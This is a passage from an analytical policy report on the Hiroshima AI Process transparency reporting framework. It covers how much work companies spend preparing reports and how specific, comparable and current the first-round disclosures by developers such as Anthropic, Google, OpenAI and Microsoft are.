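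Next, the departments draft their answers. To help them, Ema and colleagues supply a spreadsheet that the coordinator can circulate, with two sample answers to each question (one typical, one more detailed) and columns for the person responsible and the deadline. A policy team could not answer most of the questionnaire from its own knowledge. *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), a set of slides on the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) for a meeting of government AI safety institutes, lists technical input for five of the seven sections, all except those on governance and wider human interests. For instance, the section on risk evaluation needs the people who ran the adversarial tests, and the section on content provenance needs whoever built the watermarking.

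Reporting that a measure is missing also takes work. The handbook tells companies to write "not yet implemented" or "under consideration" rather than leave a question blank, and to give the reason and a timeline. Its model answer promises a policy within the next financial year. Disclosing a gap can therefore commit a company publicly to a deadline, which someone senior presumably has to approve.

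KDDI used ChatGPT to shorten the drafting. Takagi replaced "your organization" in each of the 39 questions with the company's name and gave the questions to ChatGPT, which produced first drafts from public sources within seconds. KDDI (2025) opens its published report by citing AI principles the company had already put online, the kind of source this method relies on. According to Takagi, this method greatly reduced the coordinator's workload, and using only public sources avoided problems with confidentiality. People still checked every draft, consulted the departments and obtained executives' approval. AI models have improved a lot since KDDI did this in early 2025, so drafting probably takes even less work now. But a model that works from public sources can't report a practice that nobody has written down, and people still have to approve the answers on the company's behalf.

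In the handbook's scheme, each department usually approves its own drafts, and then representatives of all the departments meet to review the whole report. Companies have reason to be careful, because under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation must attest that its information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD may remove an organisation from the public list if its conduct turns out to be inconsistent with its report. Yoichi Iida, an adviser at Japan's communications ministry who has promoted the framework from the start, acknowledged at the Tokyo event that having to report in English is a considerable burden for Japanese companies.

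Submitting the report is easy. The company fills in an online form, which it can save and finish later. The OECD's staff check that the company is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They don't assess whether the answers are true, although they may ask for supporting information that stays private.

The company then has to update its report at least every 12 months, and the OECD may ask for additional submissions in between. If a report goes unchanged for more than a year, the contact person gets a reminder and the OECD may eventually take the report down. The handbook suggests updating in the same month each year and combining the update with the company's own year-end reviews. The facts are fresh at that time of year, but the people who have to approve them may be busy with the accounts.

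### What the people who wrote the reports said

For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) approached all 19 organisations whose reports were online by the end of April 2025. Eleven companies took part: Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Salesforce from the United States, and KDDI, SoftBank, Preferred Networks, NEC, NTT, Fujitsu and Rakuten from Japan. The online interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes per company, usually with the one or two people who had drafted the report. The interviewees spoke as individuals, not for their employers, and the researchers published their remarks without names. Most interviewees also attended a meeting in Tokyo in June, where officials and academics discussed the findings.

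The effort varied with what each company had already written down. Some interviewees answered mainly by reorganising public information, while others had to collect new internal data and prepare further documents. One reason, according to the researchers' July slides, is that companies sometimes had a practice but no record of it, or only a record that outsiders could not have followed.

Several of the Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to the departments whose help they needed. Few colleagues had heard of the Hiroshima process, so the coordinators first had to convince them that a transparency report was worth their time. This was harder because the requests arrived during the busiest weeks of the year, as the Japanese financial year ends in March, just before the April deadline for the first filings. A later deadline would have solved the timing problem without disadvantaging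 readers. Companies that had signed no other framework would have had the same problem, so overlap between frameworks did not cause it.

Interviewees also spent time working out what the questions meant. Many said that the intent was unclear in places and that they did not know how much detail to give. Naohiro Furukawa of the Japanese AI company ABEJA, which reported later in 2025, had the same trouble with the terms "tier" and "unreasonable risk", and said at the Tokyo event that interpreting the questions had taken considerable effort. Companies that sell to other businesses often had documents ready for their customers but were less used to writing for the public.

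The study is the best available evidence on effort, but it is biased because all 11 companies had completed their reports. A company that looked at the 39 questions and gave up would not be included. The researchers could not interview eight organisations in time, including a South Korean preparatory school and a German consultancy as well as Anthropic, so most of the testimony comes from large companies with specialist staff. The study also covers only one framework, and the interviewees did not describe answering several at once.

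Nobody appears to have published figures for the time or money it takes to prepare a Hiroshima report. Ema and colleagues' sample questions cover the resources and support companies need, but not how much time they spent. Their handbook suggests how many meetings to hold and how long to allow for drafting, but only as a general guide for planning. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues surveyed 110 people from companies, research and public-interest groups. They heard that the time needed may put companies off, but they give no figures. Peter Sarlin's complaint in Paris about practitioners' time is therefore plausible, but it is unclear whether he meant days or months.

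Without a measurement of the work, people disagree about how burdensome it is. Ema (2025), in *広島AIプロセス(HAIP)報告枠組みとは*, a set of Japanese slides from July, lists a light burden among the advantages of the voluntary format. At the Tokyo event four months later, Mitsuhiro Hishida, who had helped to draft the Hiroshima process as a government official, called the reporting framework administratively demanding. They may be making different comparisons. A Hiroshima report should take less work than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because it needs no outside audit, but it is still a good deal of work for a document that no law requires.

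### Four costs, and what reuse does to each

The accounts describe several kinds of work, and sharing answers between frameworks would not reduce them all equally.

A company has to find the facts, such as who can stop a release or which tests it ran on its last model. This takes the most work where nobody has written them down. It also has to rewrite known facts to fit each question, with the right definitions and for the right reader. Generative AI helped KDDI most with this rewriting. Senior people in different departments also have to approve the report. They read it as a whole, so their work doesn't shrink in proportion when a few answers are already familiar.

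The last task is keeping the versions consistent. If a company changes its testing rules, its safety framework, its Hiroshima report and the documents it has given to the EU's AI Office may all be out of date, and each has its own update schedule. If the company corrects one and forgets another, a journalist or regulator can find two conflicting official descriptions of the same practice. There is less evidence about this task than about the others, because the Tokyo interviews took place within weeks of the first filing, before anyone had updated anything. Some interviewees already doubted whether once a year was the right interval.

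An example with invented numbers shows how these demands on staff time interact. Suppose a developer answers three frameworks of 40 questions each, and 24 of the questions are common to all three. Finding each fact takes 4 hours, writing each answer takes 1 hour and approving each report takes 30 hours.

| Hours (invented figures) | No reuse | Facts found once, three reports | One shared report |
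|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | 480 | 288 | 288 |
| Writing answers | 120 | 120 | 72 |
| Approval | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Total | 690 | 498 | 390 |

Three teams working separately look up 120 facts in total. If they share their notes, they look up only 72 (24 common to all three frameworks and 16 particular to each), which saves 192 hours. The company still writes 120 answers and approves three reports. If all three sponsors accepted a single report, the company would write 72 answers and approve them once, which would save another 108 hours.

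The company can make the first saving by itself, with a shared folder and a competent coordinator, but the second depends on the frameworks' sponsors. In this example, nearly two thirds of the possible saving requires no change to any framework, so when a developer complains of having to look up the same thing three times, the problem is partly internal.

Sharing facts between reports saves less time for a company with good records. If finding a fact takes 1 hour instead of 4, the total is 330 hours for three separate reports, 282 if they share facts and 174 for a single report. Sharing facts then saves only 48 hours, and moving to a single report saves another 108. A company like Microsoft, which has already published its policies, would therefore gain little from better research and would depend on the sponsors for most of any saving. Slow approval also makes a single report more valuable.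 If approval takes 100 hours per report instead of 30, and finding a fact takes 4 hours, going from three reports to one would save 248 hours, more than sharing facts does.

Even the single report takes 390 hours, including 240 for the 48 questions that appear in only one framework. Only dropping questions would remove those 240 hours. The assumption of 24 common questions is also generous, because the real frameworks differ enough in scope and definitions that a company would often have to adapt an answer rather than copy it.

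The example leaves out the work of keeping reports consistent in later years. If ten of the common facts change, finding the new ones takes 40 hours however many reports the company writes. With three reports, the company must also rewrite 30 answers and approve three documents, which brings the total to 160 hours. With one shared report, it rewrites ten answers and approves one document, for a total of 80 hours. The saving recurs every year the company reports, whereas most of the research is done in the first year.

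### Why small firms and deployers are in a different position

The 690 hours in the example are about 17 weeks of full-time work. A large developer can divide them among a dozen people in legal, security and policy departments who already do similar work. In a small firm, one person with another job to do may have to work all of them. Furukawa, for instance, had been the only person responsible for AI governance at ABEJA since joining in 2020.

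A small firm has fewer departments to persuade, so approval may take a single conversation. Getting started is harder. The firm has probably published less, which leaves it less to reorganise and gives the AI less to draw on if it tries KDDI's shortcut. It may also have no one who knows what policymakers mean by the terms in the questions. Bogen and colleagues heard that the open format, which was supposed to make participation easy, could deter companies because they first had to decide what to include and how to present it. A policy team can settle that fairly quickly, but an engineer at a small firm may first have to read other companies' reports to see what a reasonable answer looks like.

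The list of participants fits this account. Of the 24 organisations that had reported by late November 2025, Bogen and colleagues counted 18 with at least 250 employees, three with 50 to 249, and three with fewer than ten. None had between ten and 49, a range that includes many start-ups. The numbers are too small to prove much, and the framework was first aimed at developers of advanced AI, which tend to be large. The very small participants may also have had special reasons to take part, since some of the smaller organisations used their reports partly to advertise their expertise in compliance.

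Deployers often don't have the information they need for a report. A company that builds a customer-service tool on someone else's model can describe its own tests and staff training. It usually can't say how the model's developer selected the training data or what the developer's tests found, beyond what the developer has published, and the developer may have no reason to answer its questions. Spending more hours on the report would not solve this, and neither would reusing answers from another framework, since the company didn't have the information for that one either. TELUS Digital, part of a Canadian telecoms group, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Such entries are quick to write, but a report full of them gives the company little to show its customers.

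The Canadian government's toolkit identified three of the Hiroshima code's 11 actions as especially hard for small businesses that adopt AI, according to *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for new participants from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. These actions are assessing risks before a system goes into use, watching for incidents and misuse afterwards, and contributing to technical standards. For the last of these, the toolkit suggests choosing suppliers whose products follow the standards. A small deployer can therefore sometimes meet the code through its choice of suppliers, but its report then depends on what those suppliers are willing to document.

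The handbook's advice for firms with few resources is to cover the essential items thoroughly and add more only where it matters. In their slides for the safety institutes, Ema and colleagues suggested that the institutes could provide templates and advise companies before and after they report. Japan's institute already publishes guidance on adversarial testing, so advice on reporting such tests would be a small addition. The OECD simplified the 2026 questionnaire with small firms in mind, and 57 organisations had pledged to use it by its launch, according to the Japanese ministry. Making a pledge takes no work, however, and no one has measured how long the new version takes to fill in.

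### What companies say they get in return

The companies that took part mostly say the work was worth it, and many of the benefits they describe are internal. For example, a company has to establish who handles incidents before it can answer a question about it. Many interviewees in the Tokyo study said preparing the report had improved coordination between departments. The benefits that Bogen and colleagues list for participating organisations also include clarifying responsibilities, finding gaps and bringing old policies together.

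Some questions were hard to answer, which led Furukawa to notice aspects of governance that ABEJA had overlooked. Akitsugu Ito of Rakuten, an internet company, said that taking stock of its measures had shown how many of its existing IT controls it could adapt to AI. SoftBank credits the process with better ethics training and more precise rules for its own use of generative AI. At Preferred Networks, which develops language models with far fewer resources than the American companies, sales staff gained organised material for explaining the company's governance to clients.

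The external benefits are harder to establish. Muneki Nemoto of NTT reported more enquiries from institutional investors and more requests for advice from global companies. Nemoto linked both to talks NTT had given about its work, so the report may have contributed only indirectly. Nobody has compared companies that reported with similar ones that did not.

These accounts deserve some caution because most of the named ones come from a handbook and an event whose organisers wanted more companies to take part. A company that regretted the effort would have had little reason to speak at the event. The anonymous interviews are better evidence because the interviewees could complain freely. They did complain about the questions, but they still mentioned the internal benefits.

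If those benefits are real, they come mainly from gathering the facts for the first report, when a company discovers that nobody is in charge of something or that two departments follow different rules. When a second framework includes the same question, the company already has the answer. It still has to rewrite that answer, get it approved and keep the versions consistent, but it learns very little from this work. A company could therefore reasonably find its first report useful and still resent having to write a third.

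## What the first Hiroshima reports show about quality

Most of the benefits that companies describe come from preparing a report, so they would get them even if nobody read it. Customers, researchers and officials who read the report mostly need it to be specific, comparable, verifiable and current. A report is specific if the reader learns what the company does, not just that it does something. It is comparable if the reader can see how the company's practices differ from those in another company's report. It is verifiable if someone outside the company could check its claims. It is current if it describes practice at a known date and separates existing measures from planned ones.

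The sentence "we red-team our models before release" does badly on every test. To take an invented example, a company could instead write that in March 2025 a named outside firm made 500 attempts to get dangerous chemistry advice from a named model, that 40 succeeded, and that only 6 succeeded after the company retrained the model. That statement would be specific and dated, and a doubtful reader could ask the outside firm about it. It would still not be fully comparable, because a rival's 500 attempts might have been easier to resist. A company can pass the other tests on its own, but comparability also depends on what its rivals report.

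### Who has read the reports

The most thorough reading of the reports is a January 2026 study by Bogen and colleagues, a joint project of the Brookings Institution (a Washington think tank) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (a digital rights non-profit). They reviewed all 24 reports available by late November 2025; a 25th, from the Indian company Infosys, arrived in December. They also interviewed people who had helped design the framework, members of civil society, and practitioners at large developers and deployers.

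Their survey of 110 people is weaker evidence. It used a convenience sample recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group. About half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail, and awareness outside these circles is probably lower still. The paper merges the survey answers with the interviews and the authors' own reading, so readers usually can't tell how many people held a given view.

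The study also has ties to some of the companies it covers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, are general donors to Brookings, and co-author Joshua Meltzer has since left Brookings for a policy job at Amazon Web Services. Brookings states that donations did not influence the findings. The authors criticise large developers quite sharply, but without naming them. When they describe what the reports contain, they single out only TELUS Digital and Data Privacy and AI, a tiny German consultancy.

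In September 2025, the OECD published Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, which sorts by theme the practices companies described in the 20 reports it had by then. The OECD runs the scheme and wants more companies to join, and its public summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, is correspondingly warm. One of the summary's ten main findings is that research and investment in AI safety are growing. A single round of reports with few figures can hardly establish that, because there was no earlier round to compare it with. The finding presumably rests on the companies' own accounts. The analysis is more useful as a description of which practices companies mention and which they leave out.

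### General answers and few numbers

Most answers in the first round were general, even the more detailed ones. On privacy, for example, Bogen and colleagues found that companies tended to confirm that they had policies without explaining what these involved, such as how they removed personal details from training data. Answers on accountability had even less detail. Companies described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations but rarely gave results such as error rates or benchmark scores.

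The reports were vague about different things depending on the type of company. Telecoms operators and IT services firms described ethics committees, legal reviews and security protocols in an orderly way, but said little about risks specific to advanced AI. Smaller developers often described their testing in detail but gave few details about who was in charge. The developers of the largest models had the most published material to draw on, and some of them wrote at length, but they were vague about how their policies worked in practice.

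The OECD identified two more gaps. Most companies tell users when they are dealing with AI, but only a few large ones had adopted watermarks or similar technical markers for AI-generated content. Companies also varied in how open they were about their training data, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an early look at the first 19 reports. Firms that sell to other businesses were among the less forthcoming, but they often share this information privately with clients, so a customer may know much that a reader of the public report does not.

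A report's length is a poor guide to its quality. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and the typical report was 17 or 18 pages, based on the page counts that Bogen and colleagues list. The nine Japanese companies each filed between 10 and 18 pages. TELUS Digital filed 43, although it marked several sections as not applicable. Some people who had filed reports told Ema and colleagues that the longest ones were hard to read and suggested a word or page limit.

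### Four developers, one question

The first question on the 2025 form was how the company defines or classifies different types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks". This is a fair test because any large developer with a safety framework has already had to work out an answer. Four of these developers replied as follows.

| Company | Length of whole report | Answer to the first question | What the reader still has to find elsewhere |
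|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) | 10 pages | One sentence, which directs the reader to a section of the company's Transparency Hub | The whole answer |
| Google's report of the same title (2025) | 28 pages | A taxonomy of safety, privacy, security and transparency risks; "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse and for models that deceive their developers | Which capabilities the levels concern, and where each level begins |
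| OpenAI's report of the same title (2025) | 30 pages | "High" and "Critical" capability levels; three grades of tolerance; eight kinds of risk | What a model must be able to do to count as High or Critical |
| Microsoft's report of the same title (2025) | 60 pages | Three tracked capabilities (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy), with rules for low, medium, high and critical risk; three classes of restricted or sensitive use | How much help from a model counts as "significant capability uplift" |

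A reader can compare OpenAI and Microsoft to some extent, and can find a real difference in policy within a few minutes. At OpenAI, a model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them before the company develops it any further. Microsoft treated high and critical risk alike in its answer, with both leading to further review and safeguards before release. It promised to pause development only if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently mitigate. A model's rating could therefore hold up development by itself at OpenAI but not at Microsoft.

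The reports can't be compared further because neither company stated the threshold for each level. The labels may not measure the same thing, since OpenAI rated what a model can do and Microsoft assessed the resulting risk. To find out whether a particular model would count as "high" at both companies, a reader has to consult the safety frameworks that both had already published under the Seoul commitments. On this question, the Hiroshima reports serve as short summaries of those frameworks.

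More than 30 of Anthropic's 39 answers only direct readers to other pages, mostly sections of the same Transparency Hub, without summarising them. It answered a few questions in the form itself, such as how it trains staff on its safety policy and how it makes users aware that they are talking to an AI. But Anthropic's is the only one of the four reports that gives a link instead of describing how the company classifies risk.

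Many of the answers link to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, which is quite specific in places. It describes three channels for employees to raise safety concerns, including an anonymous one for suspected breaches of the company's safety policy. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on evidence from many sources, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its relatively strong transparency. The index came out more than a year after the Hiroshima report, so the company may have improved in the meantime. Still, the quality of a company's Hiroshima report seems to be a poor measure of how open the company is in general.

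Anthropic's reliance on links is an extreme case of a common practice. Bogen and colleagues found that about a third of the 24 reports used links extensively, and they distinguish links that add detail to an answer from links that replace it. Larger companies with a lot of published material relied on links more, while small firms tended to write out their answers. So the companies under the most public scrutiny and with the most to disclose could give less detail in the report itself than a firm with a handful of employees.

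About another third of the reports, possibly including some of the same ones, referred readers to the company's earlier answers. This does less harm when the earlier answer covers the point. Asked whether it used independent outside experts, OpenAI replied "Yes" and referred to its answer on testing, which named two outside evaluators, METR and Apollo. Google's reference was less helpful. Asked how test results inform what it does about risks, Google described its testing again and pointed to an earlier answer, which adds only that results help to inform launch decisions. It does not explain what kind of result would stop a launch.

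The form partly caused some of this. It allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer to the question of whether a company uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. All four companies answered "yes". These answers are the most comparable in the four reports and among the least informative. Google added an explanation in the comment box at the end of the section, but elsewhere in its report it referred readers to the yes-or-no answer, which doesn't include the explanation.

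### Comparing reports that describe different things

Those four companies are rivals that build similar models. Comparing all 24 reports is much harder because they don't all cover the same subject. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 that described company-wide practice, 10 that mixed company policy with information about particular models, and one that was mainly about a model. Eight companies wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the other ten took a mixed or different approach.

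These counts show roughly how often two reports can be compared directly. The 24 reports form 276 possible pairs. Both reports have the same scope in 123 pairs (45%), and both companies write from the same position in 88 (32%). If anything, these figures are too high, since two "mixed" reports may mix different things. Two reports picked at random will therefore usually differ in scope, position or both, whether or not the companies' practices differ.

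Inconsistent vocabulary adds to the difficulty. Ema and colleagues noticed that companies used even basic words, such as "safety", "quality" and "transparency", in slightly different senses. They also linked some of the variation in the reports' length and detail to the readers each company had in mind.

The OECD said only that comparability was "sometimes limited". Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, said the same analysis revealed wide variance, and attributed part of it to the unstructured form. Hersey also noted a trend across the reports, in which companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Readers could therefore see which outside rules the companies were watching more easily than how the companies' own rules differed.

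The tick boxes in the OECD's 2026 questionnaire should make answers easier to count. One box is for companies that define stronger safety measures for dangerous capability thresholds. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could each have ticked it, based on their 2025 answers. Readers would then easily see that all three have such thresholds, but not how OpenAI's rule differs from Microsoft's unless the companies chose to explain it.

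### What an outsider can check

The OECD checks only that a report is complete, so a sentence that begins "Please see" and gives a working link counts as an answer. The reports also receive little editing. Microsoft's answer to the first question contains the same introductory paragraph twice in a row. The slip is trivial, but anyone reading the report for its substance would probably have noticed it.

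The OECD now states this limit above its list of reports. It does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what companies submit, and the companies alone are responsible for accuracy. Companies that file may appear under the scheme's brand, but the OECD says this does not endorse their practices or certify that they follow the Hiroshima code. The disclaimers are sensible because the OECD could not realistically inspect dozens of companies, but they leave a customer who sees the brand with only the company's word.

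A company can still make its claims easier for others to check, and the four developers differed in how far they did this. On outside testing, OpenAI reported that more than 100 external testers, from 29 countries and speaking 45 languages, had tried to make GPT-4o misbehave before its release. It also named the outside evaluators of another model, o1, including METR and Apollo, and linked to the document with their results. Those evaluators could object publicly if OpenAI had misrepresented their work. Google wrote that outside groups, including "a government body", had tested Gemini 1.5, some of them full-time and others for a day or two a week, but it named none of them. Microsoft wrote that outside experts would take part in tests of its most capable models "as appropriate", which leaves almost nothing to check.

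OpenAI's figures measure the effort that went into testing, so they don't supply the hard evidence that most reports lacked. A hundred testers might find less than ten good ones. A reader would want to know how often the testers succeeded, and whether they still succeeded after OpenAI had responded. The report links to the GPT-4o documentation for the details, so here the link supports an answer rather than replacing it.

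### How quickly the reports age

Bogen and colleagues found that most companies in the first round of reports did not clearly separate measures they had introduced from those they were planning or piloting. A reader might therefore choose a supplier for a safeguard that does not exist yet. A year later, nobody could tell whether the company had carried out its plans, because it never clearly stated what it still had to do.

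Links create a different problem, because the reports were supposed to become a yearly record and a linked page can change after the report is filed. Updating the page keeps the answer current, which is an advantage over text that goes unchanged for a year, but readers can no longer see what the answer was when the company filed. Anthropic's report is dated April 2025, and a researcher who wanted to know whether the company had since strengthened or dropped a practice would need archived copies of the linked pages.

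Companies have also updated their reports less often than the yearly rule requires. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI filed on 15 April 2025, and their next reports are dated 2 October 2026, more than 17 months later. Until then, OpenAI's entry in the scheme still gave GPT-4o and o1 as its examples of outside testing. The OECD was partly responsible for the gap, as it was revising the questionnaire until May 2026 and published 31 reports together on 2 October. Sixteen of them, including Anthropic's, cover a period that had ended three months earlier.

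The OECD's list at the end of November 2026 shows that 16 of the 25 first-round participants had filed again, if an unnamed American entry is Google's. The other nine, including Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, had reports more than a year old. These companies could lose their place under the brand, according to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but their old reports were still online.

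Pledges did not reliably predict who would file. When the new version opened, the OECD (2026) named 55 organisations that had promised to complete it. Six months later, about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that did not. Some of the missing organisations may still be working on their reports, since the OECD accepts them at any time.

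It is too early to say whether the new reports are better. The OECD planned to analyse the reports it received by 1 September 2026, but it does not appear to have published its analysis by early December.

### Whether anyone should score the reports

Grading companies' reports could put pressure on those that file weak ones. Ema and colleagues presented grading criteria and a sample ranking at their meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, and some participants objected strongly. The OECD reported the same reaction, noting that participants feared a ranking would penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part.

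The worry about honesty is serious, but it is mainly an argument against using the reports to rank companies' safety practices. Suppose one company writes that it has no programme to detect insider threats and plans to start one in March, while another writes that it takes insider threats very seriously. A hurried grader might give the second company more credit, although only the first has disclosed anything. If companies learned that admitting gaps lowered their scores, they would stop admitting them. But a grader who judged the reports themselves, by tests such as the four used here, would put the first company well ahead.

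The objection about participation is harder to answer, because a company that expects a bad grade can choose not to file. A ranking that covers only the companies that report would expose them to criticism that the others escape. Graders can avoid this by including companies whether or not they report, as the Future of Life Institute does in its index. It gave failing grades to xAI and to Mistral, which came last, though neither has filed a Hiroshima report.

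After the meeting, Ema and colleagues warned against the kind of ranking they had tried out. They addressed the warning to audit firms, rating agencies and the press, and based it on Goodhart's law, the observation that once people are rewarded for a measure, they work on the measure and neglect what it was meant to capture. For example, companies graded on numbers would supply ones that are easy to raise, such as how many testers they hired, and companies graded on answering every question in full would write longer reports. Ema and colleagues would prefer readers to take a company's industry and culture into account, and would leave quality assurance and outside audits to schemes separate from the Hiroshima reports.

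That leaves readers who want to hold companies to account with little to work with. If outside checks are left to another scheme, and comparisons have to allow for each company's circumstances, the report is only a company's description of itself. Bogen and colleagues point out that this also hurts careful companies, which gain little reputation from reporting better practices than their rivals if readers cannot see the difference. They also note that companies may resist stronger comparison because it could expose gaps in their practices. The people at the Tokyo meeting were mostly officials, academics and people who had written reports. Customers and campaigners, who would have the most use for a comparison, seem to have had little voice in the discussion.

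Giving each first-round report a single score would still have been a mistake. Judged on the text of its report, Anthropic would have come last of the four large developers, mostly because of how it filled in the form rather than what it discloses. Reports can be compared without a total score. METR's count of which safety policies contain which elements does not rank companies, but it shows that some have promised to halt development under stated conditions and others have not. Someone could do the same for the Hiroshima reports, question by question, with the companies' own words beside each entry. Many first-round entries would be blank or contain only a link, and companies would have little reason to call it unfair to publish that.

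## Whether overlap or weak incentives explain poor reports

Merging the frameworks should give readers better reports if companies write thin ones because they have too many to write. If reports are thin because companies gain nothing from adding detail, or because rivals and lawyers could use it against them, merging would save staff time but leave readers with one thin report instead of several. Nobody has directly tested which explanation is right, but several studies of what companies disclose provide indirect evidence.

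### Four explanations

| Explanation | Why answers would be thin | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | The same few people answer too many frameworks | Companies with more staff for each framework write better reports, and answers get thinner when a new framework arrives |
| Vague questions | Companies do not know how much detail readers want | Nearly every company answers the same questions badly, and answers improve with examples or follow-up questions |
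| Secrecy and legal caution | Detail could help rivals, attackers or opposing lawyers | Companies avoid the same sensitive topics everywhere, however few reports they write |
| Weak incentives | Nobody rewards a good report or punishes a bad one | Companies write more where customers ask for it, and about results that make them look good |

Overload and weak incentives are harder to separate than they appear in the table. A company chooses how many people work on its reports, and it will choose a small number if good reports bring it little benefit. A team that says it didn't have time can then be right, even though the shortage results from the company's priorities.

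Effort matters to the people who do this kind of work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of earlier studies, lists four things that practitioners thought would win more support from their teams or leaders: less effort, long-term profit and reputation, demand from users, and regulation. It cites eleven studies for effort, more than for any of the others. But it covers responsible AI work in general, most of which has little to do with filling in questionnaires.

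### Whether companies with more staff write better reports

A lack of staff time probably does not explain why some of the largest developers gave less detail in their Hiroshima reports than much smaller firms did. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under intense scrutiny prefer to control what they disclose by publishing their own documents. They also found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the questionnaire later filed a report. Those that did not file knew the questions well, so confusion about the form probably did not stop them, although some may have had little to report.

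The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have published since 2023, allows a similar comparison. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, on subjects ranging from training data sources to whistleblower protection. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM came first with 95, followed by two start-ups, Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). Google scored 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. If a lack of staff time explained the low scores, two start-ups should not have beaten Google by 25 points or more.

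Google participates in more frameworks than Writer, so overload could have left its staff with less time for each one. Overload is harder to reconcile with IBM's results, because IBM had signed both the White House and Seoul commitments and still met every indicator on how it built its model.

Incentives could explain this ranking. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to other businesses, which have reason to ask about a model before they build on it. The four companies of this kind averaged more than twice the score of the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Secrecy could also explain it. IBM said its model cost $10 million, and Writer's cost even less, so neither had as much to protect as a company that has spent far more. According to the index, developers disclosed least about computing power for the models that outsiders believe used the most of it.

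The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025 while the number of frameworks was growing, as would be expected if developers were overloaded. But much of the fall may come from changes to the test and to the companies it covered. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. They also added some low-scoring companies, such as xAI. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower the second time. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while IBM rose from 64 to 95.

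Some individual losses are more informative than the averages. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. Naming a supplier takes a few seconds, so a shortage of staff can't explain the omission.

The index also found that companies that had signed the EU code scored 11 points higher on average than those that had not. This is probably because companies that are already fairly open are more willing to sign. The companies prepared their reports before the code was final, so the difference doesn't show that adding another framework improves reports.

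### How companies did on the White House commitments

The 2023 White House commitments come closest to showing what companies do when they have few other frameworks to answer. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the pledge's wording. They looked for public evidence from 16 companies up to the end of 2024, and two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator.

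The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. Apple, which joined a year after the first signatories, scored lowest, with 13%, although it could afford to hire all the staff it needed to document its practices. The average is somewhat inflated, because companies that make no audio or images usually got full marks for the promises about watermarking them. Ten or eleven companies had published nothing that counted towards the promise to protect model weights (the paper's text and its table of scores differ on Palantir).

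A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting. A company may have kept the others without publishing any evidence. The scores are also not a clean test of a single framework, because by the end of 2024 the G7 had issued the Hiroshima code and nine of the 16 companies had also accepted the Seoul commitments.

Going by the paper's table, those nine companies scored about 64% on average, and the seven that had not signed at Seoul scored about 39%. If each new pledge made companies neglect the earlier ones, the nine should have scored lower. The seven's results show that companies can do badly even with few other commitments to distract them. The gap doesn't show that a second pledge helps, because the nine include all the leading developers, whose business fits the promises better.

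The commitment on public reporting allows a closer comparison, because it covers several topics that a company would normally deal with in the same documents. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. Similarly, 12 of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index published capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Safety testing may take more work, so overload could explain part of the gap. But good capability results help sell a model, while Wan and colleagues point out that reporting risks could expose the company to lawsuits.

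### What happened when researchers asked more precisely

Vague wording made the White House commitments hard to judge. The two scorers disagreed on about a quarter of the combinations, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to promises as broad as "protecting children". The Transparency Index gives a definition and a sample answer for each indicator, and its scorers disagreed on only about a tenth. If researchers can't agree on whether a company has met a commitment, its staff can hardly know how much to write about it.

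Bogen and colleagues found the same problem in the Hiroshima questionnaire. Many of its questions asked whether a company did something but not how, and companies often didn't explain how. The Transparency Index included sample answers for the first time in 2025 and credits them with making companies' answers more alike. IBM copied the samples' format in almost all of its answers.

The index's researchers also showed companies their first scores and let them respond. On average, companies clarified or corrected their answers on 19 of the 100 indicators and gained about 10 points. Companies therefore already had some of the missing detail, and they supplied it once they knew exactly what was missing and that a score was about to be published. Eight of the index's 13 companies now disclose how they protect model weights, some of them because the researchers asked. These results are hard to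 reconcile with overload, because an additional questionnaire, with more than twice as many items as the Hiroshima one, got companies to disclose more.

### Weaknesses that have little to do with time

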